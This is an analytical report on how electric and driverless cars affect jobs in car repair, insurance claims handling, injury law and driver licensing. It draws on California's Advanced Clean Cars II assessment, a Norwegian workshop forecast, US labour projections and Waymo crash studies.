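In 2022 California adopted the Advanced Clean Cars II rule, which required carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission cars, from 35% of 2026 models to 68% of 2030 models and 100% of 2035 models. Plug-in hybrids could make up part of that share. State law requires an economic assessment of any major regulation, and the first for this rule was the California Air Resources Board's *Advanced Clean Cars II* (January 2022).

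The Board's staff used REMI, a model from Regional Economic Models, Inc., that combines an input-output model with equations for how prices, wages and spending respond to a change. They treated California as a single region with 160 industries and compared its economy with and without the rule for each year from 2026 to 2040.

They first estimated how much owners would save on maintenance, using the miles that cars of each type and age cover and the difference in maintenance cost per mile. They entered this saving in REMI as a cut in consumer spending on vehicle maintenance and repair. In the model, the cut reduces sales in car repair and retail, so those industries need fewer workers. Owners then spend the savings on other things, which adds jobs elsewhere. Where a business owns the car, the saving lowers its production costs.

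Drivers' savings are therefore largely revenue that garages lose. In the Board's final figures, owners save $7.6 billion on maintenance and repair in 2040, while the repair industry's sales fall by $4.2 billion. Retailers bear part of the difference.

The price of new cars also affects the result. Staff assumed that carmakers would pass the extra cost of building zero-emission cars on to buyers, and that a 1% rise in price would cut purchases of new vehicles by 0.4%. If cars cost 10% more, people would then buy 4% fewer but spend 5.6% more in total (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056), leaving them less money for everything else. The rule therefore reduces employment across the economy in its early years, before savings on fuel and repairs build up.

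The table shows the 2040 results from January and from a revised run that staff published in April. The row for all other industries is the total minus the listed industries.

| Industry in California | Jobs in 2040, January 2022 estimate | Jobs in 2040, April 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Car repair and maintenance | −31,982 (−13.8%) | −31,767 (−13.7%) |
| Retail trade | −47,272 (−2.5%) | −38,669 (−2.1%) |
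| State and local government | −37,924 (−1.5%) | −20,831 (−0.8%) |
| Oil refining and related products | −1,658 (−15.3%) | −1,389 (−12.8%) |
| Construction | −245 (0.0%) | +3,618 (+0.3%) |
| Electric power | +6,450 (+20.0%) | +5,649 (+17.5%) |
| Insurers | +2,454 (+1.6%) | +1,719 (+1.1%) |
| All other industries | +24,641 | +41,866 |
| Total | −85,536 (−0.3%) | −39,804 (−0.2%) |

These job losses are measured against what employment would be without the rule. The Board expected employment in California to grow with or without the rule, from about 25.5 million in 2026 to 26.3 million in 2040, so the total loss means slightly slower growth. But the 32,000 jobs lost in car repair would be a fall from today's level, because repair employment would stay flat without the rule. Dividing the jobs lost by the percentage lost gives a baseline of about 231,000 repair jobs in every year from 2026 to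 2040.

Retail loses the most jobs, partly because filling stations sell less petrol and partly because households that pay more for cars buy less in shops. The estimated retail loss may be too high, since drivers of electric cars may shop while their cars charge. Insurers gain jobs because, in the assessment, owners spend more on car insurance.

#### The lost fuel tax

Much of the projected loss of government jobs depends on staff's assumption that nobody would replace the lost fuel tax. California charges an excise tax of 51.1 cents on each gallon of petrol, which pays for roads and transit. With less fuel tax revenue, state and local governments would spend less and employ 37,924 fewer people. The California Air Resources Board acknowledged that other revenue might eventually replace the lost tax, which would shrink the job loss. Oliver (2023) also noted, in slides on the assessment, that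 the large effect on government programmes and jobs depends on other revenue not offsetting the loss.

The state seems likely to replace some of the lost road funding, because the roads still need repair and it already charges owners of zero-emission cars $100 a year. But adding the 37,924 jobs back to the total would go too far, because a new tax on electric cars would leave drivers with less to spend, so some jobs would be lost elsewhere.

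#### Why the total halved

The net loss for 2040 fell from 85,536 jobs in January to 39,804 in April, and newspapers and broadcasters usually quoted the later figure as 39,800. Between the two, the California Air Resources Board changed several assumptions:

- Staff lowered their estimates of what battery-electric cars cost to build. A medium or large electric SUV with a range of 300 miles had cost $1,592 more than a petrol one in the 2031 model year, and now cost $369 less.
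- They raised the number of electric cars that Californians would buy without the rule, because the federal government had tightened its own emission standards. The rule itself then accounted for fewer of the electric cars on the road.
- They raised the required sales shares for 2026 to 2030, which works in the opposite direction.

Staff did not say how much each change contributed to the difference of 45,732 jobs, but the table shows where it arose. Government accounts for 17,093, the unlisted industries for 17,225, retail for 8,603, construction for 3,863 and car repair for 215.

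The government figure looks the least reliable of these. In the January run, government job losses rise 62%, from 21,065 in 2036 to 34,137 in 2038, although the projected shortfall in public budgets grows by only 25%. The April run has no such jump.

The repair estimate hardly changed between the two runs because it depends on how many electric cars are on the road and how much less their owners spend on maintenance. The total is less steady because it also depends on car prices and taxes, which are harder to predict. But any error in the assumed maintenance saving would affect both runs.

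The California Air Resources Board's *Updated Costs and Benefits Analysis* (2022), which accompanied the final rule, put the net loss in 2040 at 40,816 jobs (24,995 gained and 65,811 forgone). It gives no separate number for repair jobs, but it puts the repair industry's sales 14.75% lower than without the rule, compared with 14.18% in the January estimate. Staff now expected more battery-electric and fewer plug-in hybrid sales from 2028 to 2033, which fits the slightly larger loss for garages. If jobs moved with sales as they did in the January estimate, about 33,000 repair jobs would be lost.

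There are two reasons to think the eventual effect on repair would be larger than the 2040 figure. The rule would have reached 100% of sales only in 2035, so many petrol cars would still have been in use five years later. The estimated loss also barely grows between 2038 and 2040, from 31,352 jobs to 31,982, although electric cars would still have been replacing petrol ones. This may be because staff, who describe ownership costs over ten years, left out the savings on electric cars older than that.

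#### Did California expect to lose half its mechanics?

Several reports in 2022 were much more alarming about the trade. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that California had about 60,910 auto technicians and mechanics and that more than half of those jobs would disappear over the next two decades. It attributed the calculation to the Air Resources Board. Dividing 31,767 by 60,910 gives 52%, but the two numbers are for different groups of people.

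The 31,767 jobs are in the car repair and maintenance industry, which has about 231,000 jobs in the model, including body repairers, windscreen fitters, car washers, receptionists and the owners of small garages. The 60,910 people are mechanics, many of whom work outside that industry. Nationally, 32% of mechanics work for car dealers, which the model counts as retail, so the repair industry figure leaves out any jobs they lose.

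If mechanics lost the same share of jobs as the repair industry as a whole, about 8,400 of the 60,910 would go. That is probably too few, because the industry includes body shops and car washes, which lose little work to electric cars, so mechanical workshops must lose more than the average. If half of the industry's jobs were in businesses that electric cars hardly affect, the other half would shrink by about 28%. This is a serious loss for a trade, but only about half of what the broadcaster reported.

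California's employment figures are unlikely to settle the question. The state needs a federal waiver to enforce car standards stricter than the national ones, and in 2025 Congress overturned the waiver for this rule. California sued, but carmakers have meanwhile not had to meet the sales shares that the assessment assumes. The assessment is still useful as a calculation of how a fast switch to electric cars would affect garages.

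### Norway's electric fleet and its workshops

Norway is the furthest along in switching to electric cars. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Transport's *Norway is electric* (2025), they had 88% of the market for new passenger cars at the end of 2024 but made up only 28% of the cars in use. The Ministry credits the switch mainly to taxes. Buyers of petrol and diesel cars pay high registration taxes, while buyers of electric cars pay value-added tax only on the part of the price above 500,000 kroner.

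A Norwegian garage in early 2025 therefore still worked mostly on petrol and diesel cars, and most of the electric cars it saw were fairly new. The country's car trade association expects the effect on garages to begin now. In slides from August 2025, NBF (2025) forecast that workshops would sell 11.7% less labour by 2030, with the turning point in 2026. The slides give the assumptions behind the forecast:

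- A combustion car needs 4 hours of workshop time a year, plus 1 hour for the compulsory inspection once it is more than four years old.
- An electric car needs 70% of the hours of a combustion car, or 2.8 hours a year without the inspection.
- An electric car more than seven years old needs 50%, or 2 hours.
- There are 0.51 cars per inhabitant.

These annual hours are the identity's service intensity multiplied by its hours per service. In a fleet that is 30% electric, with all the electric cars under seven years old, the average car needs 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 3.64 hours a year, excluding the inspection. That is 9% less than in a fleet without electric cars. When those same electric cars pass seven years, the average falls to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4 hours, which is 15% less. The electric share is the same in both cases, so workshops can keep losing work after that share stops rising.

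The average falls by less if the inspection takes as long for an electric car as for a petrol one. If all the cars were more than seven years old, the average would be 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4 hours instead of 5, a fall of 12%. It is unclear from the slides whether the association applied its percentages to the inspection hour.

#### Does the forecast follow from its assumptions?

The association does not show how it got from the assumptions to 11.7%, but a rough calculation comes close. At the end of 2024, 28% of the fleet was electric. If all those electric cars were under seven years old, the fleet needed about 3.66 hours per car. If the electric share reaches 55% by the end of 2030, and 20 percentage points of that are cars more than seven years old, the average car will need 0.45 × 4 + 0.35 × 2.8 + 0.20 × 2 = 3.18 hours, 13% less than in 2024. If population growth also adds 2% to the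 number of cars, total hours will fall by about 11%.

The turning point in 2026 also makes sense because cars sold in 2019, when electric cars were already a large part of the Norwegian market, turn seven that year. From then on, each year another large group of electric cars in the model drops from 70% to 50% of a combustion car's hours.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on the 50% figure, which is also the hardest to check. When the association made the forecast, few electric cars were more than seven years old, and those were early models with small batteries. Modern ones may age better, but they may also develop expensive battery or electronic faults that nobody has yet seen in large numbers. If old electric cars needed 70% of the hours, as young ones do, the fleet in the rough calculation would need 3.34 hours per car, and the fall since 2024 would be about 9% before accounting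 for any growth in the number of cars.

Assuming a constant number of cars per inhabitant seems safer. In a 2024 survey that the association presented with the forecast, fewer than 2% of people whose car was up to twelve years old were considering going without a car.

#### What the association left out

NBF says its forecast leaves out software updates that let makers fix faults remotely and possible gains in workshop efficiency, both of which would reduce the hours that workshops sell. It also leaves out extra warranty work and new services, which would increase those hours.

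Warranty work may matter most in the short run. New electric models have had many faults, and makers pay workshops to fix them while the warranty lasts. In the same slides, the association says that the cars are starting to work properly, that warranty work is falling and that the effect could come quickly. It puts the loss of turnover at 40%, apparently per electric car, since workshops also sell fewer parts. If that is right, figures from the first years of electric cars understate how much work workshops will lose, because some of the work in those years came from faults in new models.

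Carmakers also have considerable control over routine work in Norway, because most owners follow the recommended service schedule. In the 2024 survey, 97% of owners of cars up to five years old kept to the maker's intervals, as did 89% of owners of cars six to twelve years old. Doubling the service interval on an electric car therefore nearly halves the number of scheduled visits, which a forecast based on wear alone would miss.

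Employment figures cannot yet test the forecast, because it puts the turning point in 2026 and there are no figures for that whole year yet. Later figures will need careful interpretation, since an industry count would include body shops and tyre shops along with mechanical workshops, and garages may keep staff through a slack year if they expect trouble hiring again. Counting the hours that workshops sell for cars of each age and type would test the forecast's assumptions more directly.

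The Norwegian assumptions help to judge the claim that California would lose more than half its mechanics. Under these assumptions, a fleet made up only of electric cars more than seven years old would still need half the workshop hours of a combustion fleet. California's fleet in 2040 would have been far from this, with many petrol cars still in use and many electric cars only a few years old.

### Mechanics in the United States

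Electric cars make up a far smaller share of cars in the United States, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the repair trade there to grow. It counted 805,600 automotive technicians and mechanics nationwide in 2024, including the self-employed, who hold 14% of the jobs. It projected 839,200 in 2034, a rise of 4%, compared with 3% for all occupations.

The Bureau's reasons fit the identity for service workers well. It expects more vehicles to be in use, which increases the installed base. Owners are keeping their vehicles longer, and older vehicles need more servicing, which raises service intensity. Cars with advanced safety systems also need additional calibration and repair. For example, automatic emergency braking relies on cameras and radar that a technician must realign after some repairs. However, the Bureau says electric vehicles may limit some future demand because they need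 less maintenance.

The Bureau does not say how much it lowered its projection to account for electric cars. Norwegian data on workshop hours suggest that hours fall by 3% for every 10 percentage points of the fleet that switch to young electric cars. If the electric share in 2034 were about 13 points higher than the Bureau allowed for, the projected 4% growth would disappear (1.04 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.13) = 1.00). With the California waiver gone, a surprise of that size looks less likely than it did in 2022.

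The Bureau's overestimates for bank tellers are a reason for some caution. But people replace their cars much more slowly than they change their banking habits, so a mistake about electric cars would take longer to show up and leave more time to correct it.

#### A shortage and a shrinking trade at the same time

American garages and dealers have complained for years, including in 2026, that they cannot find enough technicians. A shortage today is compatible with less work later, and the Bureau's figures help explain why. The shortage therefore does not show that electric cars are no threat to mechanics, although people often take it as evidence of that.

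The Bureau expects about 70,000 openings for mechanics a year, equal to 8.7% of the 2024 workforce. About 3,400 of these come from growth, and the other 66,600 arise because mechanics retire, leave the labour force or move to other occupations. The trade therefore has to recruit about 8% of its workforce each year to stay the same size, and employers can struggle to do that even when the total amount of work is falling.

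By the same arithmetic, a trade could shrink without many layoffs. In California's January estimate, the repair industry loses jobs fastest between 2034 and 2036, at about 3,100 a year, or 1.5% of the remaining jobs. If workers there leave at the national rate for mechanics, employers could absorb the whole loss by leaving about one in five vacancies unfilled. Railway boilermakers lost about 13% of their jobs a year, far more than ordinary departures could cover.

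Averages like these don't show who loses most. A mechanic in her twenties can learn high-voltage work, and there will be vacancies for her. A 55-year-old who has spent his career rebuilding gearboxes is in a harder position, as is a small garage owner who has borrowed money for exhaust and engine equipment.

Pay is a rough check on how severe the shortage is, because employers desperate for mechanics would probably raise wages until more people entered the trade. The median mechanic earned $49,670 in May 2024, almost the same as the $49,500 median for all American workers. Mechanics at car dealers earned more, at $58,580. These figures don't show whether pay is rising, but they don't suggest that mechanics can demand whatever wage they want. Many mechanics also have to buy their own hand tools, which makes the job less attractive than the wage suggests.

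In the same slides that forecast 11.7% less work, Norway's car trade association, NBF, announced an advertising campaign to improve the trade's reputation and attract recruits, starting in September 2025. Workshops could still need recruits if enough mechanics leave each year. But a 17-year-old who answers the advertisement will probably qualify around 2030. If the forecast is right, workshops will by then be selling about an eighth less labour, and electric cars will make up a much larger share of it.

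## Insurance, claims handling and crash repair

Electric cars take engine and exhaust work away from garages but leave body shops much as they were, because people still drive them and crash. Driverless cars may instead take work away from body shops, because so far they have crashed much less often than cars driven by people, though they need tyres and servicing like any other car. Fewer crashes would also mean less work for several other trades.

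### How a crash becomes work

After a crash, the car's owner, or someone the driver has injured, files a claim with an insurer. An adjuster works out whether the policy covers the loss and how much to pay. An appraiser may inspect the car at the body shop and estimate the cost of repair, which the adjuster includes in the settlement. The body shop then repairs and repaints the car. If someone is hurt and the two sides disagree about blame or money, each side may hire a lawyer.

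The identity for service workers fits these trades if miles driven replace the number of cars:

workers = miles driven × claims per mile × hours per claim ÷ hours per worker per year

Insurers track "frequency", the rate of claims, and "severity", the average cost of a claim. Severity includes parts, paint, medical bills and damages as well as labor, so it can rise while the hours worked per claim stay the same.

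Safer cars have fewer crashes, but newer technology can make each repair take longer, because technicians have to recalibrate cameras and radar and, on an electric car, may have to check the battery for damage. If claims become 20% less frequent, hours per claim must rise by 25% to keep the same number of people in work (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

### How often driverless cars crash

The most direct evidence on claims comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers). *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, counted third-party liability claims, which other people make against whoever caused a crash. It covered 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody in the driver's seat in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, up from 3.8 million in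 their earlier study. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims per mile than a benchmark for human drivers matched by postal area.

Those percentages are based on very few claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims. At human rates, the same miles would have produced about 75 and 25. A fleet that averaged seven injury claims over that distance would record two or fewer about 3% of the time, so the true reduction in injury claims could be nearer 70% than 92%.

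Waymo employees also co-wrote the study, and the company supplied the mileage data. Swiss Re has some reason to be careful, since a reinsurer that underestimates claims loses money, but it may also want driverless fleets as customers. The comparison with human drivers is imperfect because insurers usually record where a car is kept, not where it is driven, and Waymo's cars stayed off motorways in those years.

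The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, got a smaller figure using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government for their driverless cars. Many of these describe scrapes that a human driver would never report, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 22% as reportable or possibly reportable.

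Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. People driving in the same areas, also excluding motorways, had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. The reduction ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, but in Austin Waymo's rate was 3% higher, based on two crashes. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Institute's president described the cars as safer "on a limited scale".

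Teoh and colleagues used Waymo's mileage, because no other company publishes enough, but they did not rely on Waymo's judgement of its crashes. Their results may not apply to other companies' cars. They also did not know how many miles Waymo's cars and human drivers each drove on each kind of street. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, so some of the difference may come from where the cars drove.

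#### Why liability claims fell more than crashes

Much of the gap between 68% and about 90% probably comes from who caused the crashes. Teoh and colleagues thought the Waymo car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did, but they were hit from behind at a rate only 40% lower. When a human driver runs into a Waymo car, the claim goes to that driver's insurer, and the liability study leaves it out. An adjuster still has to handle that claim, and a body shop may have two cars to repair.

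The 88% and 92% figures therefore describe the work of the fleet's own insurer. For adjusters and body shops in general, 68% is the better starting point. For injury lawyers, the relevant figure is the 81% drop in crashes that hurt somebody. Part of that drop is unrelated to driving skill, since 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to injure. Waymo's own more recent figures are 0.02 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.22, but these also count crashes, not claims.

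#### Driver assistance in ordinary cars

Most cars will have human drivers for years, so features such as automatic emergency braking may affect these trades more than driverless cars do over the next decade. Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo with drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, which have more of these features. Waymo's advantage over these drivers was slightly smaller, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

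In those two comparisons, Waymo's rate of property damage claims is 12% of the average driver's and 14% of the newer-car driver's, which imply that newer cars have about 14% fewer claims than average (0.12 ÷ 0.14 = 0.86). The same calculation gives about 20% fewer injury claims. Because the inputs are rounded, the first figure could be anywhere from 7% to 21%, and some of the difference may come from how people who buy newer cars drive.

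The Institute's earlier studies of automatic emergency braking suggest an effect of similar size. They found that the system prevents roughly half of police-reported rear-end crashes. Rear-end collisions made up 31% of human drivers' crashes in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, so halving them would remove about 16% of the total.

The table shows how far the working time on each case would have to rise to make up for these reductions.

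| Change | Fall in frequency per mile | Hours per case must be multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Newer cars with human drivers, property damage claims | about 14% | 1.2 |
| Newer cars with human drivers, injury claims | about 20% | 1.25 |
| Waymo, crashes worth reporting to police | 68% | 3.1 |
| Waymo, crashes with injuries | 81% | 5.3 |
| Waymo, property damage claims against the fleet | 88% | 8.3 |
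| Waymo, injury claims against the fleet | 92% | 12.5 |

Costlier repairs could plausibly offset the fall in crashes with driver assistance, but repairs would have to take about three times as long to offset the fall with driverless cars.

#### How few miles this covers

The reductions apply only to miles that driverless cars take over from people, which are still a tiny share of all miles driven. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026), Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, five times its present fleet. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover a billion miles, compared with more than three trillion for all vehicles in the United States.

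At the rates in the liability study, human drivers would cause about 3,950 claims over a billion miles and Waymo about 435. If an adjuster spends ten hours on a claim, a reduction of 3,500 claims would eliminate the work of about 20 full-time jobs, out of the 376,100 listed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*. At a hundred hours per claim, the loss would be about 200 jobs. Robotaxis may also add to traffic, by driving empty between passengers or by replacing bus trips, and the extra miles would lead to some additional claims.

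### Costlier repairs, but not always more work

Electric cars cost more to repair after a crash than petrol cars, though the gap is narrowing in Canada. *Gap between EV, ICE repair costs narrows to record low in Canada* (Vorano, 2026) reports data from Mitchell, a claims technology company, for the second quarter of 2026. The average repairable claim was $6,645 for a battery-electric car and $5,411 for one with a combustion engine. The difference of $1,234, or 23%, is the smallest Mitchell has recorded. The gap is similar in Britain, where *Hidden cost of EVs* (Jervis) uses figures from AX to give an average repair cost of £6,363 for an electric car in June 2026, 20% more than for petrol and diesel cars.

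Larger bills do not show how many more hours body shops work. Suppose labour made up 40% of the petrol car's $5,411 bill, or about $2,160. Repairing the electric car would take 57% more hours if the whole extra $1,234 paid for labour at the same hourly rate, but no more hours if it all paid for parts.

The Canadian data suggest that parts explain much of the gap. Carmakers' own parts made up 85% of parts spending on electric cars, against 61% on combustion cars, where shops can buy more from cheaper suppliers. Shops were also more likely to replace a damaged part on an electric car than to mend it. Fitting a new door usually takes less skilled work than straightening the old one, so some of the money goes to the factory instead of the body shop. Jervis reports that electric cars also take longer to repair, so the hours probably rise, but by less than the 57%. Vorano adds that tariffs between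 Canada and the United States could widen the gap again by making carmakers' parts more expensive.

High repair costs can also reduce work for body shops. When a repair would cost too much relative to the car's value, the insurer declares the car a total loss. An adjuster still settles the claim, but the car goes to a salvage yard. In October 2026 Claims Journal reported that total losses had become more frequent and that more drivers were paying for repairs themselves. Repairs that drivers pay for themselves give work to body shops but not to adjusters. The number of claims can therefore change differently from the number of repairs, so the two trades need separate forecasts.

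Driverless cars carry expensive sensors in exposed places, and Teoh and colleagues note that a very minor impact can damage them and put the car out of service. Of the 372 driverless Waymo incidents in their sample, 308 were too slight for a reasonable person to report. The owner of an ordinary car might leave a scratched bumper alone, but a fleet operator has to check that the sensors still work. So the repair work on these cars has probably fallen by less than 68%. Local body shops may not get this work, because a company with thousands of identical cars can employ its own technicians at its depots.

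Waymo's fleet is too small to have affected total employment in body shops. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment in the trade would grow 3% by 2031, compared with 5% for all occupations (CollisionWeek, *U.S. Department of Labor Projects Auto Body and Glass Employment to Increase*, 2022). The trade had about 171,000 workers in 2021, nearly thirteen times the current number of auto damage appraisers. An 8% fall in crash repair work would therefore eliminate about as many jobs in body shops as losing every appraiser.

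### Software that estimates damage from photographs

AI also reduces claims work directly, whether or not cars crash less. A driver photographs the damage with a phone, and software identifies the damaged parts and calculates an initial estimate. The appraiser doesn't have to visit the body shop, and the adjuster checks a figure instead of preparing one. Photographs cannot show a bent bracket behind an intact bumper, so some cars still need an inspection once the shop has taken them apart. Insurers also use drones to photograph the roofs of houses, and AI can summarise policies and other documents for adjusters.

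This is displacement, so an exposure score would reflect it but would miss the effect of fewer crashes.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics accounts for this software in its employment projections. Machovec and colleagues report that the Bureau expected the number of claims adjusters, examiners and investigators to fall by 4.4% between 2023 and 2033, and the number of auto damage appraisers by 9.2%, because the technology lets insurers handle claims with fewer employees. The August 2026 projections are almost the same. From 2025 to 2035, the Bureau expects the number of adjusters to fall by 5%, from 376,100 to 355,500, and the number of appraisers by 9%, from 13,500 to 12,400, while employment in all occupations grows by 3.5%.

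As with mechanics, ordinary departures could cover the loss, since the Bureau expects the two occupations together to lose about 2,200 jobs a year but have about 21,600 openings. Adjusters earned a median of $78,000 a year in May 2025, compared with $52,530 for people who repair car bodies and glass, so the decline leaves fewer fairly well-paid jobs for people without a degree.

#### Did the Bureau count fewer crashes?

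The Bureau's profile probably did not take driverless cars into account. It lists software that evaluates photographs, faster data processing and AI among the causes of change. It mentions natural disasters as a possible source of demand for adjusters, but doesn't mention crashes.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' table of factors behind its 2024–34 projections is consistent with this. The table shows whether the change in each occupation comes from demand, productivity or some other cause. For adjusters and appraisers, the Bureau lists only "productivity change", which it attributes to software and AI.

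That table doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only the share of each industry's workforce that an occupation makes up. The Bureau would more naturally account for a fall in crashes at an earlier step, when it projects how much insurers and repair shops will produce. Those projections extend past relationships, so they may already include some of the gradual effect of automatic braking. The same reasoning does not apply to a sudden spread of driverless cars. The Bureau made no adjustment for driverless vehicles, even for truck drivers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) is still based on the assumption that technology will advance at its historical pace, with adjustments only where there is convincing evidence of a lasting change.

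For appraisers the omission could be large, because nearly all their work starts with a damaged car. If every car had as few property damage claims as newer cars do now, and each claim took as long to appraise as before, appraisers would lose about 14% of their work. That is more than the Bureau expects them to lose from all causes in a decade, although the fleet would take longer than that to change so much. The effects of faster estimates and fewer crashes multiply, so their combined effect has to be calculated separately. Adjusters are better protected because many handle other kinds of claims. About 13% work for the federal government and 7% for health insurers, and others deal with houses, fires and floods.

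### Who pays when nobody is driving

When a person causes a crash, the claim is usually against that person, and their insurer pays. If software was driving, an injured person can instead argue that the company running the car was careless, or that the car or its software was defective, which is a product liability claim against the maker. Waymo is largely both the operator and the maker, because it develops the software and runs the service.

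Countries deal with this differently. In Germany, a vehicle's registered keeper is liable for most injuries it causes, even without being at fault, so a fleet operator takes the place of the private owner. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself must compensate the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim's claim stays much like an ordinary one, and a second dispute may follow between the companies.

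*Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) describes a single partnership with Allianz Partners that covers motor fleet insurance, general and product liability, digital claims handling and vehicle recovery as Waymo prepares to start in Germany. A private motorist would have arranged some of these separately, through an agent, an adjuster and a local tow company.

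#### Agents and underwriters

Demand for insurance agents depends on the number of customers, not the number of crashes. A household that gives up its car because robotaxis are cheap also gives up its policy, and the agent loses the commission. A fleet of 20,000 cars may need only one insurance programme, which a few specialists can negotiate. Agents would lose less if people bought their own driverless cars, because they would still want cover for theft, hail and any driving they did themselves. California's projected gain in insurance jobs from electric cars depended on private owners paying for more cover, so a switch to shared fleets would not produce the same gain.

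Underwriters decide whether to insure a risk and on what terms. For ordinary drivers, software already makes many of these decisions, and the Bureau expects automated systems to reduce the number of underwriters needed. Driverless fleets are harder to automate, because there is so little past experience to go on. Jang explains the problem through credibility theory, the method that insurers use when a customer's own record is too short to trust. The price rests on a weighted average:

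estimated claim rate = Z × the customer's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate of the whole group

The weight Z lies between 0 and 1. In the standard version, Z equals w ÷ (w + K), where w is the amount of driving on record. K increases with the chance variation in each customer's record and decreases as the real differences between customers grow.

Jang applied a more elaborate version of this to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, treating each city as a customer, and found weights between 0.12 and 0.46 for a city's own record. If a city had 2 crashes per million miles and the group average was 5, the estimate would be 3.6 with a weight of 0.46 and 4.6 with a weight of 0.12. The group average still gets more than half the weight in every city. Older records also lose some of their value because each new version of the software changes the risk, whereas a population of human drivers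 changes much more slowly.

NAMIC, an association of American mutual insurers, wants credible figures on the frequency, severity and causes of claims and on repair costs before its members price automated miles differently from human-driven ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Until insurers have these figures, pricing a fleet takes unusual skills, which creates some work for actuaries and specialist underwriters. But a few fleets cannot support as many of these jobs as millions of private policies did for ordinary underwriters.

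#### Injury lawyers

Injury lawyers are likely to have fewer cases, and the remaining ones will probably be harder. After a typical rear-end collision, the lawyers know who was at fault and argue mostly about money. A claim that a driving program was defective may depend on software records, expert witnesses and the company's testing, which take far more hours to deal with. If injury crashes fell by 81%, as in the table, hours per case would have to rise more than fivefold to keep lawyers' total hours the same. Some product liability cases do take that long, but most small injuries would not be worth the expense.

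American injury lawyers' income may fall less than their hours, because they usually take a share of what the client wins. In Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026), a leading underwriter warns that lower injury rates may not reduce losses from robotaxi liability in American courts. Juries may be more willing to make "nuclear verdicts", which are exceptionally large awards, against a large technology company than against a careless motorist. A few such awards would keep a small number of specialist firms busy but do little for the many lawyers who depend on routine claims.

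### Insurance for AI mistakes

The question of who pays also arises for AI outside cars. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares. A company's general liability policy may not cover such a loss, because insurers wrote most of these policies without AI in mind. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that standard motor, property and liability policies don't usually cover the risks of self-driving cars, humanoid robots and factory automation either.

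Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In July of that year the trade publication Claims Journal reported growing interest in AI exclusions. Others sell AI cover separately. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by an AI tool's errors.

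An exclusion leaves the business to carry the risk, buy a separate policy or stop using the tool, and only the separate policy creates work for an underwriter. Pricing that policy is difficult for the same reasons as pricing one for a robotaxi, because there are few past claims and the next version of the model may behave differently. The insurer therefore needs somebody to test the system before it offers cover, and perhaps again after each update. PYMNTS describes insurers charging for robots by the day and for robotaxis by the mile, which suits a risk that depends on how much the machine is used. Cover for a chatbot's mistakes is harder to price, since one wrong answer may cost as much as an air ticket and another a great deal more.

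## Driver licensing, inspection and enforcement

Fewer crashes mean less work for adjusters and body shops regardless of the law, but driving examiners have work only as long as the law requires a test. When a company's software drives, the passenger needs no licence, and the state has to decide what to require of the company instead.

### Rules for drivers and rules for cars

Some traffic rules apply to the person driving and others to the vehicle, which largely determines whose work driverless cars threaten.

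| Work | What the rule applies to | When a company's software drives |
|---|---|---|
| Driving lessons and tests | The person who drives | Fewer people learn |
| Tickets for speeding, illegal turns and so on | The person who drives | Police can only report the company |
| Traffic courts | The person who contests a ticket | Fewer cases |
| Parking tickets | The vehicle | The owner still pays |
| Registration and safety inspection | The vehicle | The work continues for each vehicle |

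Inspectors' jobs are fairly safe, since driverless cars still have brakes that wear out. Driverless heavy trucks must also still stop at the California Highway Patrol's weigh stations, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Parking officers also keep some of their work. The Washington Post reported that San Francisco gave Waymo's cars 589 parking tickets in 2024, totaling about $65,000. But a robotaxi that keeps moving or returns to a depot between passengers will park less than a private car.

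### Lessons and tests

The number of driving tests depends on how many people start to drive. If robotaxis became so cheap that 30% of each year's 17-year-olds didn't learn, first tests would fall by about 30% within a year or so, even though nearly every older adult would still have a licence and people would still drive most of the cars. Examiners are in a similar position to film processors, who lost work as soon as customers stopped shooting film.

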